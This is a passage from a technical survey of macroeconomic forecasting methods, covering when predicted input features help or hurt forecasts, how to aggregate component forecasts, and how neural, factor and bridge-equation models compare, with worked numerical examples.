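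## Predicting economic features first and how accurate they must be

In their main exercise, McCracken and McGillicuddy gave each model the true future path of a second variable. A forecaster working in real time has only a prediction of that path, and if the prediction is inaccurate enough, the resulting forecast is worse than one made without it.

Let $I_T$ stand for everything the forecaster knows at date $T$, $x$ for the feature and $y$ for the target. A two-stage forecast is then

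$$\hat x_{T+h|T} = \hat m_h(I_T), \qquad \hat y_{T+h|T} = \hat g\big(\hat x_{T+h|T}\big).$$

where $\hat m_h$ is the feature model and $\hat g$ is the fitted same-month relation.

### The detour adds no information

Combining the two stages gives the forecast $\hat y_{T+h|T} = \hat g(\hat m_h(I_T))$. A direct forecast can be any function of $I_T$, including this one, so the best direct forecast is at least as accurate. Under squared error, the best direct forecast is the conditional mean, $E[y_{T+h} \mid I_T]$.

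A linear relation, $y = \beta x + e$, shows what the two-stage forecast can miss. The best direct forecast is

$$E[y_{T+h}\mid I_T] = \beta\,E[x_{T+h}\mid I_T] + E[e_{T+h}\mid I_T].$$

Even with the true $\beta$ and the best possible feature forecast, the two-stage forecaster can predict only the part of $y$ that depends on $x$ through $\beta$. If $y$ is inflation and $x$ is unemployment, a rent increase that landlords have already announced will raise inflation without passing through unemployment. Only the direct forecaster can use that news.

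The argument assumes that both forecasters have the same information and that the direct forecaster can find the best function of it, which requires a flexible model and unlimited data. Neither assumption fits macroeconomic forecasting very well.

Take the second one. Suppose $k$ predictors known today explain a share $R^2$ of the variance of $x$ and affect $y$ only through $x$. Let $\sigma_v^2$ be the variance of $x$ that they leave unexplained and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of $e$. With $T$ observations, and ignoring the overlap between multi-step errors, estimation error adds approximately the following to the MSFE:

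$$\text{direct: } \frac{k}{T}\big(\beta^2\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2\big), \qquad \text{two-stage: } \frac{k}{T}\,\beta^2\sigma_v^2 + \frac{1}{T}\,R^2\sigma_e^2.$$

The direct regression estimates all $k$ coefficients with both kinds of noise present. The two-stage forecaster estimates $k$ coefficients for $x$, which $e$ does not affect, and then the single coefficient $\beta$. Let $\beta=0.5$, $\text{Var}(x)=4$, $\sigma_e^2=1$ and $R^2=0.5$. With known coefficients, either forecast would have an MSFE of 1.5. With 20 predictors and 100 observations, the direct MSFE rises to 1.80 and the two-stage MSFE to about 1.61.

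This advantage depends on the assumption that the predictors predict $y$ only through $x$, but the assumption needn't be exactly true. In the example, the two-stage forecast remains better until the predictors explain roughly 8 percent of the variance of $y$ other than through $x$. Giacomini (2015) argues more generally in *Economic theory and forecasting* that an incorrect restriction can improve forecasts and a correct one may not.

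A longer record for the feature helps further. If the target has 100 observations but the feature and its predictors have 500, the two-stage estimation error in the example falls from 0.105 to 0.025, while the direct estimation error stays at 0.30. Knowing the relation between the feature and the target in advance also helps. GDP equals the sum of its spending components by definition, so forecasters don't have to estimate that relation, and Giacomini counts accounting identities among the few theoretical restrictions that have proved useful. Knowing $\beta$ reduces this error by only 0.005 here, but a network used in place of $\hat g$ could have hundreds of weights to estimate.

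The assumption of equal information fails when someone else supplies the feature forecast. Professional forecasters read budgets and follow announcements that never enter a statistical dataset. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) gives an example from Japan, where governments announce rises in value-added tax (VAT) well ahead. Published forecasts of Japanese inflation were detectably better than a constant average for at least six quarters ahead, the longest horizon tested, when the test period included the effects of large VAT changes, but for only three or four quarters when it excluded them. An ordinary regression on past data doesn't contain the announced tax change, though a direct forecaster could enter it by hand, which would restore equal information.

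### When a bad feature forecast does harm

These advantages disappear if the feature forecast is too inaccurate. Ashley (1983), in *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, worked out how accurate the forecast must be.

Measure $x$ and $y$ from their averages, and let $y = \beta x + e$ with $\beta$ known. The two-stage forecast is $\beta\hat x$, and its error is

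$$y - \beta\hat x = \beta(x-\hat x) + e.$$

If the error in the feature forecast is unrelated to $e$, the MSFE is $\beta^2\,\text{MSE}(\hat x) + \sigma_e^2$. A forecaster who drops $x$ from the model predicts the average of $y$ and has an MSFE of $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(x) + \sigma_e^2$. Subtracting one from the other, using the feature forecast makes things worse whenever

$$\text{MSE}(\hat x) > \text{Var}(x).$$

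With $\beta = 0.5$, $\text{Var}(x) = 4$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, omitting $x$ gives an MSFE of $0.25(4) + 1 = 2$. Including a forecast of $x$ with a mean squared error of 3 lowers the MSFE to 1.75, while a forecast with a mean squared error of 5 raises it to 2.25. The threshold is 4 whatever the value of $\beta$, so an unemployment forecast with a larger error makes the inflation forecast worse even if the two variables are strongly related, and a larger $\beta$ increases the damage.

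The threshold of $\text{Var}(x)$ is lenient because the alternative to a feature forecast is rarely the plain average. Past inflation, for example, may help predict future unemployment. If the other variables in the model explain 30 percent of the variance of $x$, the feature forecast helps only if its mean squared error is below $0.7\,\text{Var}(x)$.

*A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (Allen, 1984) reports that Ashley's tests left some doubt about the benefit of any feature forecast with a ratio above about 0.7. Its example is cranberry yields in Massachusetts from 1932 to 1979. A model with a time trend and two indicators of farming technology had a mean squared error of 57.32. Adding the actual February temperature reduced the error to 49.87. But the growers' cooperative wanted a forecast in December, and using a forecast of February's temperature instead raised the error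 to 60.52. The temperature forecast had passed the condition, with a mean squared error of 15.71 against a variance of 17.19.

According to the formula, the yield error should have been about 56.7. The formula assumes that temperature forecast errors are unrelated to everything else that affects yields, and with 48 harvests, a chance correlation is enough to make its result wrong. The condition is therefore more reliable for rejecting features than for accepting them. July's temperature forecast failed outright, at 3.20 against 2.98.

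### How far ahead published forecasts are useful

Ashley applied the condition to macroeconomic forecasts from various sources and found that, with a few exceptions, forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead often failed it. In one example, commercial forecasts of the features were so inaccurate that a model using only the target's own past seemed preferable.

A ratio above 1 in a short sample could be due to chance. In *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts*, Lin, Chou and Chou (2011) developed three formal tests of this comparison, one based on the ratio of the error to the variance, one on the difference between them, and one Bayesian. They demonstrated the tests on six macroeconomic series from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

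Breitung and Knüppel tested the average forecasts that Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters for the G7 countries and the euro area. Their sample has at most 79 quarters, from 1996 to 2016. One test compares the mean squared error with the variance, as Ashley did, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. Each test starts with the current quarter and moves to longer horizons until it can no longer reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are uninformative. The table gives the last horizon at which each test rejected this hypothesis, in quarters, where 0 is the current quarter.

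| | US, error test | US, correlation test | Median country, error test | Median country, correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth on previous quarter | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Consumption growth on previous quarter | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Inflation over the past year | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Change in 3-month interest rate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Inflation looks the easiest to forecast mostly because of how annual inflation is calculated. Annual inflation two quarters from now includes one quarter that has already been published, so a forecaster can do better than predicting the average without knowing anything about the future. Much of the inflation in a second quarter, the current one, is also known because the survey takes place late in the quarter. In *The trouble with predictions* (2018), a summary of the same study, Breitung and Knüppel infer that forecasts of quarterly inflation are probably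 useless from the next quarter on.

The definition of growth matters for GDP too. In *How Far Ahead Can We Forecast?*, Isiklar and Lahiri (2007) found that consensus GDP forecasts for 18 developed countries had some value up to 18 months ahead. Their target was annual growth, which depends partly on quarters that are already over.

Most of these features can't be usefully predicted twelve months ahead, as a forecaster who wants inflation at that horizon would need. But the tests' null hypothesis is that a forecast is useless, and they often miss weak predictive power. In a simulation where the forecast had weak predictive power one quarter ahead, the two tests detected it in 33 and 50 percent of samples of 50 observations, and in 51 and 62 percent of samples of 100. The error test also uses the average over the evaluation period, which no forecaster knew in advance. The GDP forecasts therefore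 have no detectable value after two quarters, but they may still have some.

Central-bank projections have a separate problem as inputs. Breitung and Knüppel note that the Eurosystem's three-year projections rest on assumed interest rates, which makes them closer to scenarios than to forecasts at long horizons. A two-stage forecaster who uses such a projection also adopts its assumed interest-rate path.

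### Why optimal forecasts pass and real ones fail

An optimal feature forecast can never fail the condition. Its error $v$ is uncorrelated with the forecast itself, because otherwise the forecaster could use the correlation to improve it. Since $x = \hat x + v$, the variances add up, and

$$\text{MSE}(\hat x) = \text{Var}(x) - \text{Var}(\hat x) \le \text{Var}(x).$$

As the horizon grows, a feature becomes harder to predict, and its optimal forecast stays closer to its average. When the feature can't be predicted at all, the optimal forecast equals the average, and using it is as accurate as leaving the feature out. If using a feature's forecast is less accurate than leaving the feature out, that is therefore evidence that the forecast contains avoidable errors.

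One such error is poor scaling. Without assuming that the forecast is optimal, but still measuring everything from its average,

$$\text{MSE}(\hat x) = \text{Var}(x) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x,\hat x) + \text{Var}(\hat x).$$

This mean squared error exceeds $\text{Var}(x)$ exactly when $b = \text{Cov}(x,\hat x)/\text{Var}(\hat x)$, the slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts, is below one half. An optimal forecast has a slope of 1, so a forecast with the right average fails when it moves more than twice as much as it should. For example, if a feature follows an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.8 and the forecaster predicts no change, $b$ is $0.8^h$ at a horizon of $h$ months. This is 0.51 at three months and 0.41 at four, so the forecast just passes at three months and fails from four onward. At four months its mean squared error is 1.18 times the variance. Multiplying the latest deviation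 from the average by 0.41 instead of 1 lowers that ratio to 0.83 using the same information.

Estimation error has a similar effect. A regression with 20 predictors and 100 observations has a mean squared error about 20 percent above the variance that the predictors leave unexplained, so it meets the condition only if the predictors truly explain at least a sixth of the variance of $x$. Many macroeconomic variables are less predictable than that a year ahead.

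Structural breaks are another source of error. If average unemployment moves from 5 to 7 percent and the forecasts keep returning to 5, their squared errors contain an extra 4 points that rescaling cannot remove. Leaving unemployment out of the model may not help, because the shift in unemployment also moves inflation.

### Outside variables after a break

Many forecasting systems contain variables that the main model doesn't explain, such as commodity prices, exchange rates or trading partners' output. Forecasters predict these variables separately, or "off-line". In *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, Hendry and Mizon (2011) ask how much they improve forecasts when the economy changes.

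Suppose the average of $x$ moves from $\rho$ to $\rho^*$ and nothing else changes. In the first period after the shift, omitting $x$ gives an average error in $y$ of $\beta(\rho^*-\rho)$, while forecasting $x$ off-line gives an average error of $\beta(\rho^* - E[\hat x])$. The off-line forecast reduces the bias only if its average is closer to $\rho^*$ than $\rho$ is. With $\beta=0.5$ and a move from 5 to 7, omitting $x$ gives a bias of 1. An off-line forecast of 6 halves that bias, but a forecast of 10 produces a bias of −1.5.

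If the average of $x$ has not moved, an accurate forecast of $x$ does nothing to reduce the bias. This is surprising, and one of their simulations shows how it happens. The process is

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x$ averages 5, so $y$ averages 10. After 100 observations the coefficient on $y_{t-1}$ jumps to 0.75, and $y$ starts to drift towards a new average of 20. A model that knows $x$ exactly but still uses 0.5 predicts 10 on average in the next period, while the true average is 12.5. A model without $x$ also predicts 10 on average. Both models failed badly over the five periods after the break, and to about the same extent. When $x$ averaged zero, the same change in the coefficient left the forecasts within their expected range, because there was then no average for it to shift.

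These results concern bias. Omitting a relevant $x$ generally increases the variance of the errors even when it doesn't change the bias, and Ashley's condition covers the variance. Bias and variance are hard to separate in practice. Hendry and Mizon split the one-step forecast error into 19 sources, nine of which involve the outside variables, and conclude that tracing a particular error to its source must be nearly impossible.

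### Fitting on actual features, forecasting with predicted ones

So far $\beta$ has been the true relation between $y$ and $x$. That is what a forecaster estimates from past values of both, but it may be the wrong coefficient to apply to a forecast. If $e$ is unrelated to the forecast, a regression of $y$ on $\hat x$ has the slope

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(y,\hat x)}{\text{Var}(\hat x)} = \beta\,b.$$

For an optimal feature forecast, $b=1$ and the two coefficients are equal. For a noisy forecast, $b$ is below one, and a model trained on actual features reacts too strongly to the noise. Fitting the relation to an archive of past feature forecasts corrects this. The table continues the example with $\beta=0.5$, $\text{Var}(x)=4$ and $\sigma_e^2=1$, where omitting $x$ gives an MSFE of 2.

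| Feature forecast | Its mean squared error | MSFE of $y$, fitted on actual $x$ | Slope fitted on forecasts | MSFE of $y$, fitted on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 3 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| True value plus noise | 3 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| True value plus noise | 5 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 1.56 |
| Unrelated to $x$ | 5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.00 |

The forecast in the third row fails Ashley's condition but still contains useful information, which the smaller coefficient recovers. The coefficient goes to zero in the last row because that forecast contains no useful information. With enough archived forecasts, the repaired model never does worse than a model that omits the feature. Ashley allowed for both cases in 1983, concluding that either many medium-range forecasts were no better than an average or direct substitution of $\hat x$ for $x$ was "a luxury that we cannot afford".

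Economists were slow to adopt the remedy. When a reviewer suggested it to Allen in 1984, Allen replied in a footnote that no published work seemed to describe it, and that with unbiased forecasts it should give the same result as screening out bad features. The third row is a counterexample to the second claim. The forecast there is unbiased and screening would discard it, but fitting on it cuts the MSFE from 2 to 1.56.

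Weather forecasters had long faced the same choice and have names for both options. In the *perfect prognostic* method, as defined in the Glossary of Meteorology, the forecaster fits a relation to observed variables and then applies it to a weather model's output as though that output were perfect. In *model output statistics*, or MOS, the forecaster fits the regression with the weather model's own forecasts as predictors. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, MOS goes back to work by Glahn and Lowry in 1972 and is the gold standard under ideal circumstances.

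As expected, in a National Weather Service comparison of rain forecasts at three US locations, the MOS probabilities moved towards the long-run average at longer lead times and the perfect-prognostic ones did not. The perfect-prognostic forecasts tended to overstate the chance of rain, increasingly so as lead time grew. The winter was abnormally dry, which could account for some of the overstatement.

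The drawback of MOS is that it needs a long archive of forecasts from an unchanged model, while observations go back much further. *The use of perfect prog forecasts to improve model output statistics forecasts* (Vislocky and Young, 1989) addresses this by using the perfect-prognostic forecast as an input to the MOS equation. Another solution, which Glahn (2008) discusses in *Reforecasts*, is to run today's weather model over past years and fit the MOS equation to the results.

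An economist who builds the feature model can do the same by running it at each past date on the data available then. The model's in-sample fitted values can't replace these forecasts, because least squares with an intercept forces $b=1$ in the sample it was fitted on. A regression of $y on fitted values therefore shows no need to shrink, however badly the feature model overfits. With 100 observations and 20 predictors unrelated to $x$, the fitted values appear to explain about a fifth of the variance of $x$. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) accordingly requires training on forecasts issued at the time or on rolling out-of-sample forecasts.

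The same reasoning applies to early data that statisticians will later revise. *Forecasting with measurement errors in dynamic models*, a Bank of England paper, finds that the best weight on an observation depends on its measurement error, and that forecasters should sometimes ignore the most recent data.

### When the relation is a neural network

In a linear relation, one multiplier repairs the mismatch. For a network trained on actual features, the best function to apply to a forecast is

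$$E\big[g(x)\mid \hat x\big],$$

the average of the curve $g$ over the values that $x$ might take given the forecast. This generally differs from $g(\hat x)$ even when the feature forecast is optimal, because of the plug-in bias described earlier. Suppose $g(x) = \max(0,x)$, a common hidden unit, and the feature forecast is 0 with normally distributed errors of variance 3. The network outputs 0, but the average outcome is 0.69. Multiplying the forecast by any constant still gives 0.

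A network trained on archived forecasts can learn the averaged curve, which rounds off the kink. That curve changes with the horizon, because forecasts for month twelve are more uncertain than those for month one, so the network needs training examples from the horizon at which it will be used. An archive like the Consensus one, with 79 quarters, provides little data for training a flexible model this way.

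A substitute that takes less computation is to train on actual features with random noise added, scaled to the size of past forecast errors. This suits feature forecasts that equal the truth plus noise. If the feature forecast is optimal, the method shrinks the coefficient too much, though the loss of accuracy can be small. In the linear example, training this way for an optimal forecast with a mean squared error of 3 gives a coefficient of 0.29 instead of 0.50 and raises the MSFE from 1.75 to 1.80.

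### Tests of neural forecasters with true and predicted inputs

Recent neural forecasters can take the future values of other series as inputs, but almost all tests of this ability come from outside macroeconomics. *$t_0$* (2026) evaluates a large pretrained forecaster on 30 tasks with known future inputs, mainly electricity and retail sales. It places its FRED-MD and FRED-QD tasks in a separate group of 12, where the model receives only past values of the other series. This literature also uses "known" loosely. *LightGTS-Cov* (2026) counts weather forecasts among its "future-known" inputs, which causes no mismatch between training and forecasting as long as the model is also trained on weather forecasts.

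Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, compared forecasts made with true inputs to forecasts made with inaccurate ones. They forecast hourly electricity demand a day ahead, using future temperatures and, in California, wind and solar generation. To imitate forecasts of these inputs, they fitted a simple time-series model to each input, measured the spread of its errors, and added random noise of that size to the true values. They tested Chronos-2, a pretrained model, both as supplied and after further training on the demand data. They trained TimesNet, a smaller network, from scratch. The table shows mean absolute errors for California.

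| Model | No future inputs | True inputs | Half-size noise | Full-size noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, as supplied | 604 | 550 | 618 | 733 |
| Chronos-2, further trained | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 |
| TimesNet | 698 | 549 | 555 | 572 |

Every model improves when given the true future inputs. On one dataset, adding full-size noise to those inputs makes both versions of Chronos-2 do worse than with no future inputs, while TimesNet keeps most of its gain. On the other two datasets, from New England and an unnamed utility, Chronos-2 still does better with the noisy inputs than without them. With noise five times as large, every model in the table does worse than with no future inputs on all three datasets.

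Ashley's condition alone would probably not have predicted the harm in California, since the errors of a reasonable time-series model are normally smaller than the variance of temperature. Two things make a neural forecaster more vulnerable. First, past demand and temperature are already informative about tomorrow, so a model that leaves out the noisy input has much more to go on than an average. Second, Kaljevic and colleagues added noise only when making predictions, so the models had learned to rely on exact inputs. Their test does not separate the harm caused by inaccurate inputs from the harm caused by this mismatch, and training on noisy inputs might remove much of the damage. They suggest that TimesNet is more robust because it represents a series by its dominant cycles, but they did not test this. The noise they added is also independent from hour to hour, whereas a forecast of unemployment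 that is too low in March will usually be too low in April too.

Another remedy is to have the model determine how much to rely on each input. *JudgeCast* (2026) assesses every outside series before using it and compares this approach with feeding the series directly into a pretrained forecaster. Direct feeding was more accurate when the inputs were correctly aligned in time, but its errors rose much more sharply when the inputs were shifted.

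## Forecasts built from components, factors and learned economic quantities

Inflation is calculated from the prices of items in the consumer basket, such as food. A forecaster who predicts every price can add up the forecasts using published weights, without estimating the relation between features and target that a predictor such as unemployment would require. GDP is also a sum, of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Giacomini considers such identities useful but is less sure that economic theory helps to predict how each component evolves.

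### Adding up components

The error of a sum depends on how the component errors move together. For two errors with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$,

$$\text{Var}(e_1+e_2) = 2 + 2\rho,$$

which is 1 if $\rho=-0.5$ and 3 if $\rho=0.5$. In GDP, errors can offset each other. If households unexpectedly buy more imported cars, the forecasts of consumption and imports are both too low, but imports enter with a minus sign, so the two errors cancel. Errors in consumer prices are more likely to reinforce each other, since an unexpected jump in the oil price raises petrol, heating and air fares together.

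Headline inflation, the rate for the whole basket, averages hundreds of items. With $n$ equally weighted items, each with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with every other, the error variance of the average is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

For 100 items and $\rho=0.1$ this is 0.109, and nearly all of it comes from the part the errors share. If a better model removes 40 percent of the item-specific variance, the RMSFE of each item falls by 20 percent, but the RMSFE of the average falls by less than 2 percent, because the item-specific errors had already mostly averaged out.

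Components are more useful when they differ in persistence. Suppose one component follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 and the other is pure noise, each with variance 1. A forecaster who sees only their sum can't tell whether a high value will last. The table gives the MSFE for the sum, assuming the forecaster knows all the coefficients.

| Data used | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
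| Latest value of the sum | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| All past values of the sum | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Both components | 1.19 | 1.92 |

The component forecaster's advantage is large at one month and tiny at twelve, when little of today's persistent component remains.

Evidence from actual inflation data is mixed. *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies in which adding up forecasts helped. Bermingham and D'Agostino (2014) found that adding up forecasts of more components improved forecasts of annual inflation, and Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2003) found that adding up country forecasts was more accurate than forecasting euro-area inflation as a whole. *Forecasting euro area inflation* (Hubrich, 2005) tested several linear models and found that adding up component forecasts was not necessarily better than forecasting the aggregate twelve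 months ahead.

### Component data without component forecasts

In the example above, a regression of the sum twelve months ahead on today's two components would, with unlimited data, have coefficients of 0.28 and 0 and give the same forecast as predicting each component and adding the predictions. The gain in the last row of the table therefore comes from the component data, and the forecaster can get it without forecasting any component.

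In *Combining disaggregate forecasts or combining disaggregate information to forecast an aggregate*, Hendry and Hubrich (2011) proposed including component data in a model of the aggregate. This has an advantage when components affect one another. For example, if food prices help to predict restaurant prices, a regression of the aggregate on both can use that connection, while separate models that use only each component's own past cannot. However, a regression on hundreds of components has hundreds of coefficients, which leads to estimation error, so Hendry and Hubrich suggest selecting variables or compressing them first. Their simulations and their tests on US inflation before and after 1984 supported the approach.

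Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, extend the idea to individual prices, using the quotes behind the UK consumer price index, tens of thousands a month from 1996 to 2024. Because products come and go, the quotes can't serve as a fixed list of inputs. Instead, they describe each of 11 spending categories by the share of prices that didn't change and the average and deciles of the changes that did occur. They feed these statistics and their lags into gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. The forecasts are direct, for horizons of 1 to 24 months.

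Before 2020, a seasonal time-series model of headline inflation alone was more accurate than the model with price quotes at every horizon. After 2020, the model with price quotes was more accurate at nearly every horizon, and its advantage was largest at long ones. Chen and colleagues also combined these two forecasts with one from macroeconomic data, using weights that shift towards whichever has recently done best. The combination was about as accurate as the time-series model before 2020 and had a lower mean absolute error at all 24 horizons afterwards. The weight on the price quotes peaked in 2023.

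Chen and colleagues conclude that price quotes are valuable only after large shocks. This fits economic models in which the spread of price changes across firms matters mainly when shocks are large. However, the evidence comes essentially from one inflation surge, because the data after 2020 contain only two full, non-overlapping 24-month periods. Part of the improvement also came from month-of-year indicators, which contain no information from price quotes.

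### Recurrent networks for the consumer price hierarchy

Detailed price indexes are noisy and often have short histories, which makes it hard to train a network for each. *Forecasting CPI Inflation Components with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (Barkan, Benchimol and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by training each index's network with information from the broader index that contains it. In the US CPI, white bread belongs to bread, bread to bakery products, and so on up to all items. The dataset has 424 indexes over eight levels below the headline, from January 1994 to March 2019. The headline has 303 monthly observations, compared with an average of 123 for all indexes.

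Each index $n$ has its own small recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of its state to overwrite each month. Training minimises the forecast errors plus a penalty for moving the network's weights $\theta_n$ away from those of its parent,

$$\frac{\tau_n}{2}\,\lVert\theta_n-\theta_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2, \qquad \tau_n = e^{\alpha + C_n},$$

where $C_n$ is the correlation between the two series. With $\alpha=1.5$, the value used, $\tau_n$ is 4.5 for an index uncorrelated with its parent and 12.2 for one that moves in step with it. An index with few observations stays close to its parent because it has little data to outweigh the penalty.

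Barkan and colleagues trained on the first 70 percent of each series and tested on the rest, running the networks recursively for horizons beyond one month. Each network uses the last four months as inputs. The table gives RMSFEs relative to an AR(1). "Separate" networks have the same design but no link to the parent.

| Indexes | Linked, 1 month | Linked, 9 months | Separate, 1 month | Separate, 9 months |
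|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 424 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Level 1 (broadest groups) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Level 8 (most detailed) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Headline | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The links help most at the bottom of the hierarchy, where each index has the least effect on headline inflation. The headline has no parent, so the two designs are identical there, and neither is meaningfully better than the AR(1). An ordinary network with one hidden layer did better on the headline, at 0.92 one month ahead and 0.94 nine months ahead. A linear regression on past inflation and unemployment scored almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.95.

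Barkan and colleagues wanted the component forecasts themselves and did not add them up. The earlier calculation suggests that a 20 percent gain in the component forecasts could shrink to very little in their sum.

Even the gain in the components may be partly due to a weak benchmark. One month ahead, the linked network's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.24 with the outcomes. A forecast with that correlation can explain at most 6 percent of its target's variance, so its RMSFE is at least 97 percent of the RMSFE from always predicting the test-period average. If the network's RMSFE is also 22 percent below the AR(1)'s, the AR(1)'s must have been about a quarter higher than that of a constant forecast. This arithmetic is rough because the figures are averages over very different series, but a constant forecast would have been a useful addition to the comparison.

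In *BiHRNN*, Vilenko (2025) added links in the other direction, so that detailed indexes also influence the networks above them, and tested the design on three countries. The figures are again RMSFEs relative to an AR(1).

| | All indexes, links from parent only | All indexes, links both ways | Headline, trained on headline alone | Headline, links both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
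| Canada | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Norway | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Vilenko concludes that headline data alone are enough to forecast the headline and recommends that future work use nothing else. The table supports this only for the United States. In Canada and Norway, component data improved the network's headline forecasts, although the AR(1) was still more accurate in Canada. These findings are tentative because the Canadian test covers only about 30 months and the Norwegian one 43.

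The original design also scores 1.03 in Vilenko's US results, against 0.78 in Barkan and colleagues' test. The AR(4) benchmark had almost twice the average RMSFE of the AR(1) in Vilenko's US results, while the two were level in the earlier study. Three extra coefficients are unlikely to raise the error that much, so the studies probably differ in how they handle the data or fit the autoregressions.

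### Averaging a path of monthly forecasts

Growth over a year is also a sum, over months instead of items. A forecaster can fit one direct model for average growth over the next $h$ months, or fit a direct model for each month and average the $h$ forecasts:

$$\hat y^{\,\text{path}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\widehat{\Delta Y}_{T+j|T}.$$

Here $\Delta Y$ is growth in a single month. No forecast feeds into another, so this *path average* is not recursive.

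The two methods give identical forecasts when both use ordinary least squares with the same predictors and dates. They can differ when the model penalises large coefficients, as most machine-learning methods do in some form. *Ridge regression*, for example, adds a penalty $\lambda$ on squared coefficients. With one predictor $x$, it multiplies the least-squares slope by $\sum x^2/(\sum x^2+\lambda)$.

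Suppose $\sum x^2$ is 100 and the least-squares slopes are 0.6 for next month's growth and 0.2 for the month after. A penalty of 25 in every regression multiplies each slope by 0.8, so forecasting the two-month average directly and averaging the two monthly forecasts both give a slope of 0.32. But forecasters usually tune the penalty for each model. If the penalty is zero for the first month, where the relation is strong, and 100 for the second, where it is weak, the monthly slopes become 0.6 and 0.1, and the path average has a slope of 0.35.

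Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared the two methods on ten US monthly series from FRED-MD. For 1980 to 2017, they forecast average growth, or average change for unemployment, over horizons of up to 24 months. They used three penalised or stepwise linear methods and two tree-based methods, each with 16 sets of inputs, alongside an autoregression and a factor model.

The most accurate model was usually a path average for industrial production, employment, unemployment, income and consumption. For consumer prices, producer prices and the money stock, the most accurate model at six to twelve months always predicted the average outright.

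The largest gains from path averaging were about 0.30 in pseudo-$R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the forecast explains. If a direct forecast had an MSFE equal to 80 percent of that variance, a gain of 0.30 would lower the MSFE to 50 percent of the variance and cut the RMSFE by 21 percent. Much of the advantage came around recessions. In the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, direct year-ahead forecasts of employment and income stayed close to their long-run averages, while the path averages adjusted much sooner.

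Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the gains to the smaller number of predictors each model has to include. Suppose growth in each of the next twelve months depends on 25 predictors, with no overlap between months. A model for a single month has to include only 25 predictors, but a model of the twelve-month average has to include all 300. In their random forests, which average many decision trees, the important predictors of income and employment for the first month did differ from those for months five to twelve.

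For inflation, the same predictors matter at every horizon, mostly because inflation is persistent, and using a separate model for each month can then make forecasts worse. A predictor that adds 0.05 points to growth in each of twelve months may be too weak for any monthly model to keep, so the path average omits it. It also adds 0.05 points to average growth, but averaging removes some of the monthly noise, so a model of the average is more likely to detect it.

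This explanation fits the pattern in the results, though measures of variable importance don't prove it. The test period also ends before the pandemic, during which monthly growth rates were far more erratic.

### Common factors

Instead of adding up pieces of the target, a forecaster can work from the common factors in a large dataset. The usual model is

$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + \xi_t,$$

where $X_t$ contains perhaps a hundred series, $F_t$ a handful of factors and $\xi_t$ whatever is specific to each series. *Principal components* estimate the factors as the weighted averages of the series that explain the most variance in the whole dataset.

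A forecaster can predict the factors and map them to the target, or regress the future target directly on today's factors. Suppose a single factor follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 and the target is $y_t = 0.5F_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ follows its own AR(1) with coefficient 0.6. The two-stage forecast three months ahead is $0.5(0.9^3)F_T = 0.365F_T$, which leaves out the part of $e_T$ that will persist. The best forecast is

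$$0.365\,F_T + 0.6^3\,e_T = 0.257\,F_T + 0.216\,y_T.$$

A direct regression on the factor and the latest value of the target estimates these two coefficients without modeling either process. A two-stage forecaster can get the same result by forecasting $e$ separately, but it must then model the dynamics of both processes correctly.

Boivin and Ng (2005), in *Understanding and comparing factor-based forecasts*, tested whether this matters in practice. When the dynamics were simple and known, five methods of forecasting with factors performed about equally well. With the more complicated dynamics typical of real data, the most accurate method forecast the series directly and left the factors' dynamics unspecified. This is consistent with Pesaran and colleagues' tests, in which recursive factor models forecast prices poorly.

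Factors also work well as inputs to nonlinear models. In the FRED-MD comparison, the best model for consumer and producer prices at most horizons was a random forest that used only the factors, their lags and past values of the target. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that a few factors usually gave better forecasts than the series themselves, even though tree-based models can handle hundreds of series. For industrial production, however, the best models at 3 to 12 months left out the factors. Factors from a more elaborate dynamic method brought little benefit over principal components, a finding that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare to Boivin and Ng's result for linear models.

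### Bridge equations for GDP

A bridge equation maps monthly indicators to quarterly GDP. How much of the indicator the forecaster has to predict depends on the arithmetic of quarterly averages. Let $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ be an indicator's growth rates in the three months of the quarter, and $g_0$ and $g_{-1}$ those in the last two months of the previous quarter. The growth of its quarterly average is approximately

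$$\tfrac13\left(g_3 + 2g_2 + 3g_1 + 2g_0 + g_{-1}\right).$$

The first month of the quarter has three times the weight of the last, because a rise in the first month lifts the level in all three. If monthly growth rates are independent and equally variable, they contribute to the variance in proportion to their squared weights of 1, 4, 9, 4 and 1.

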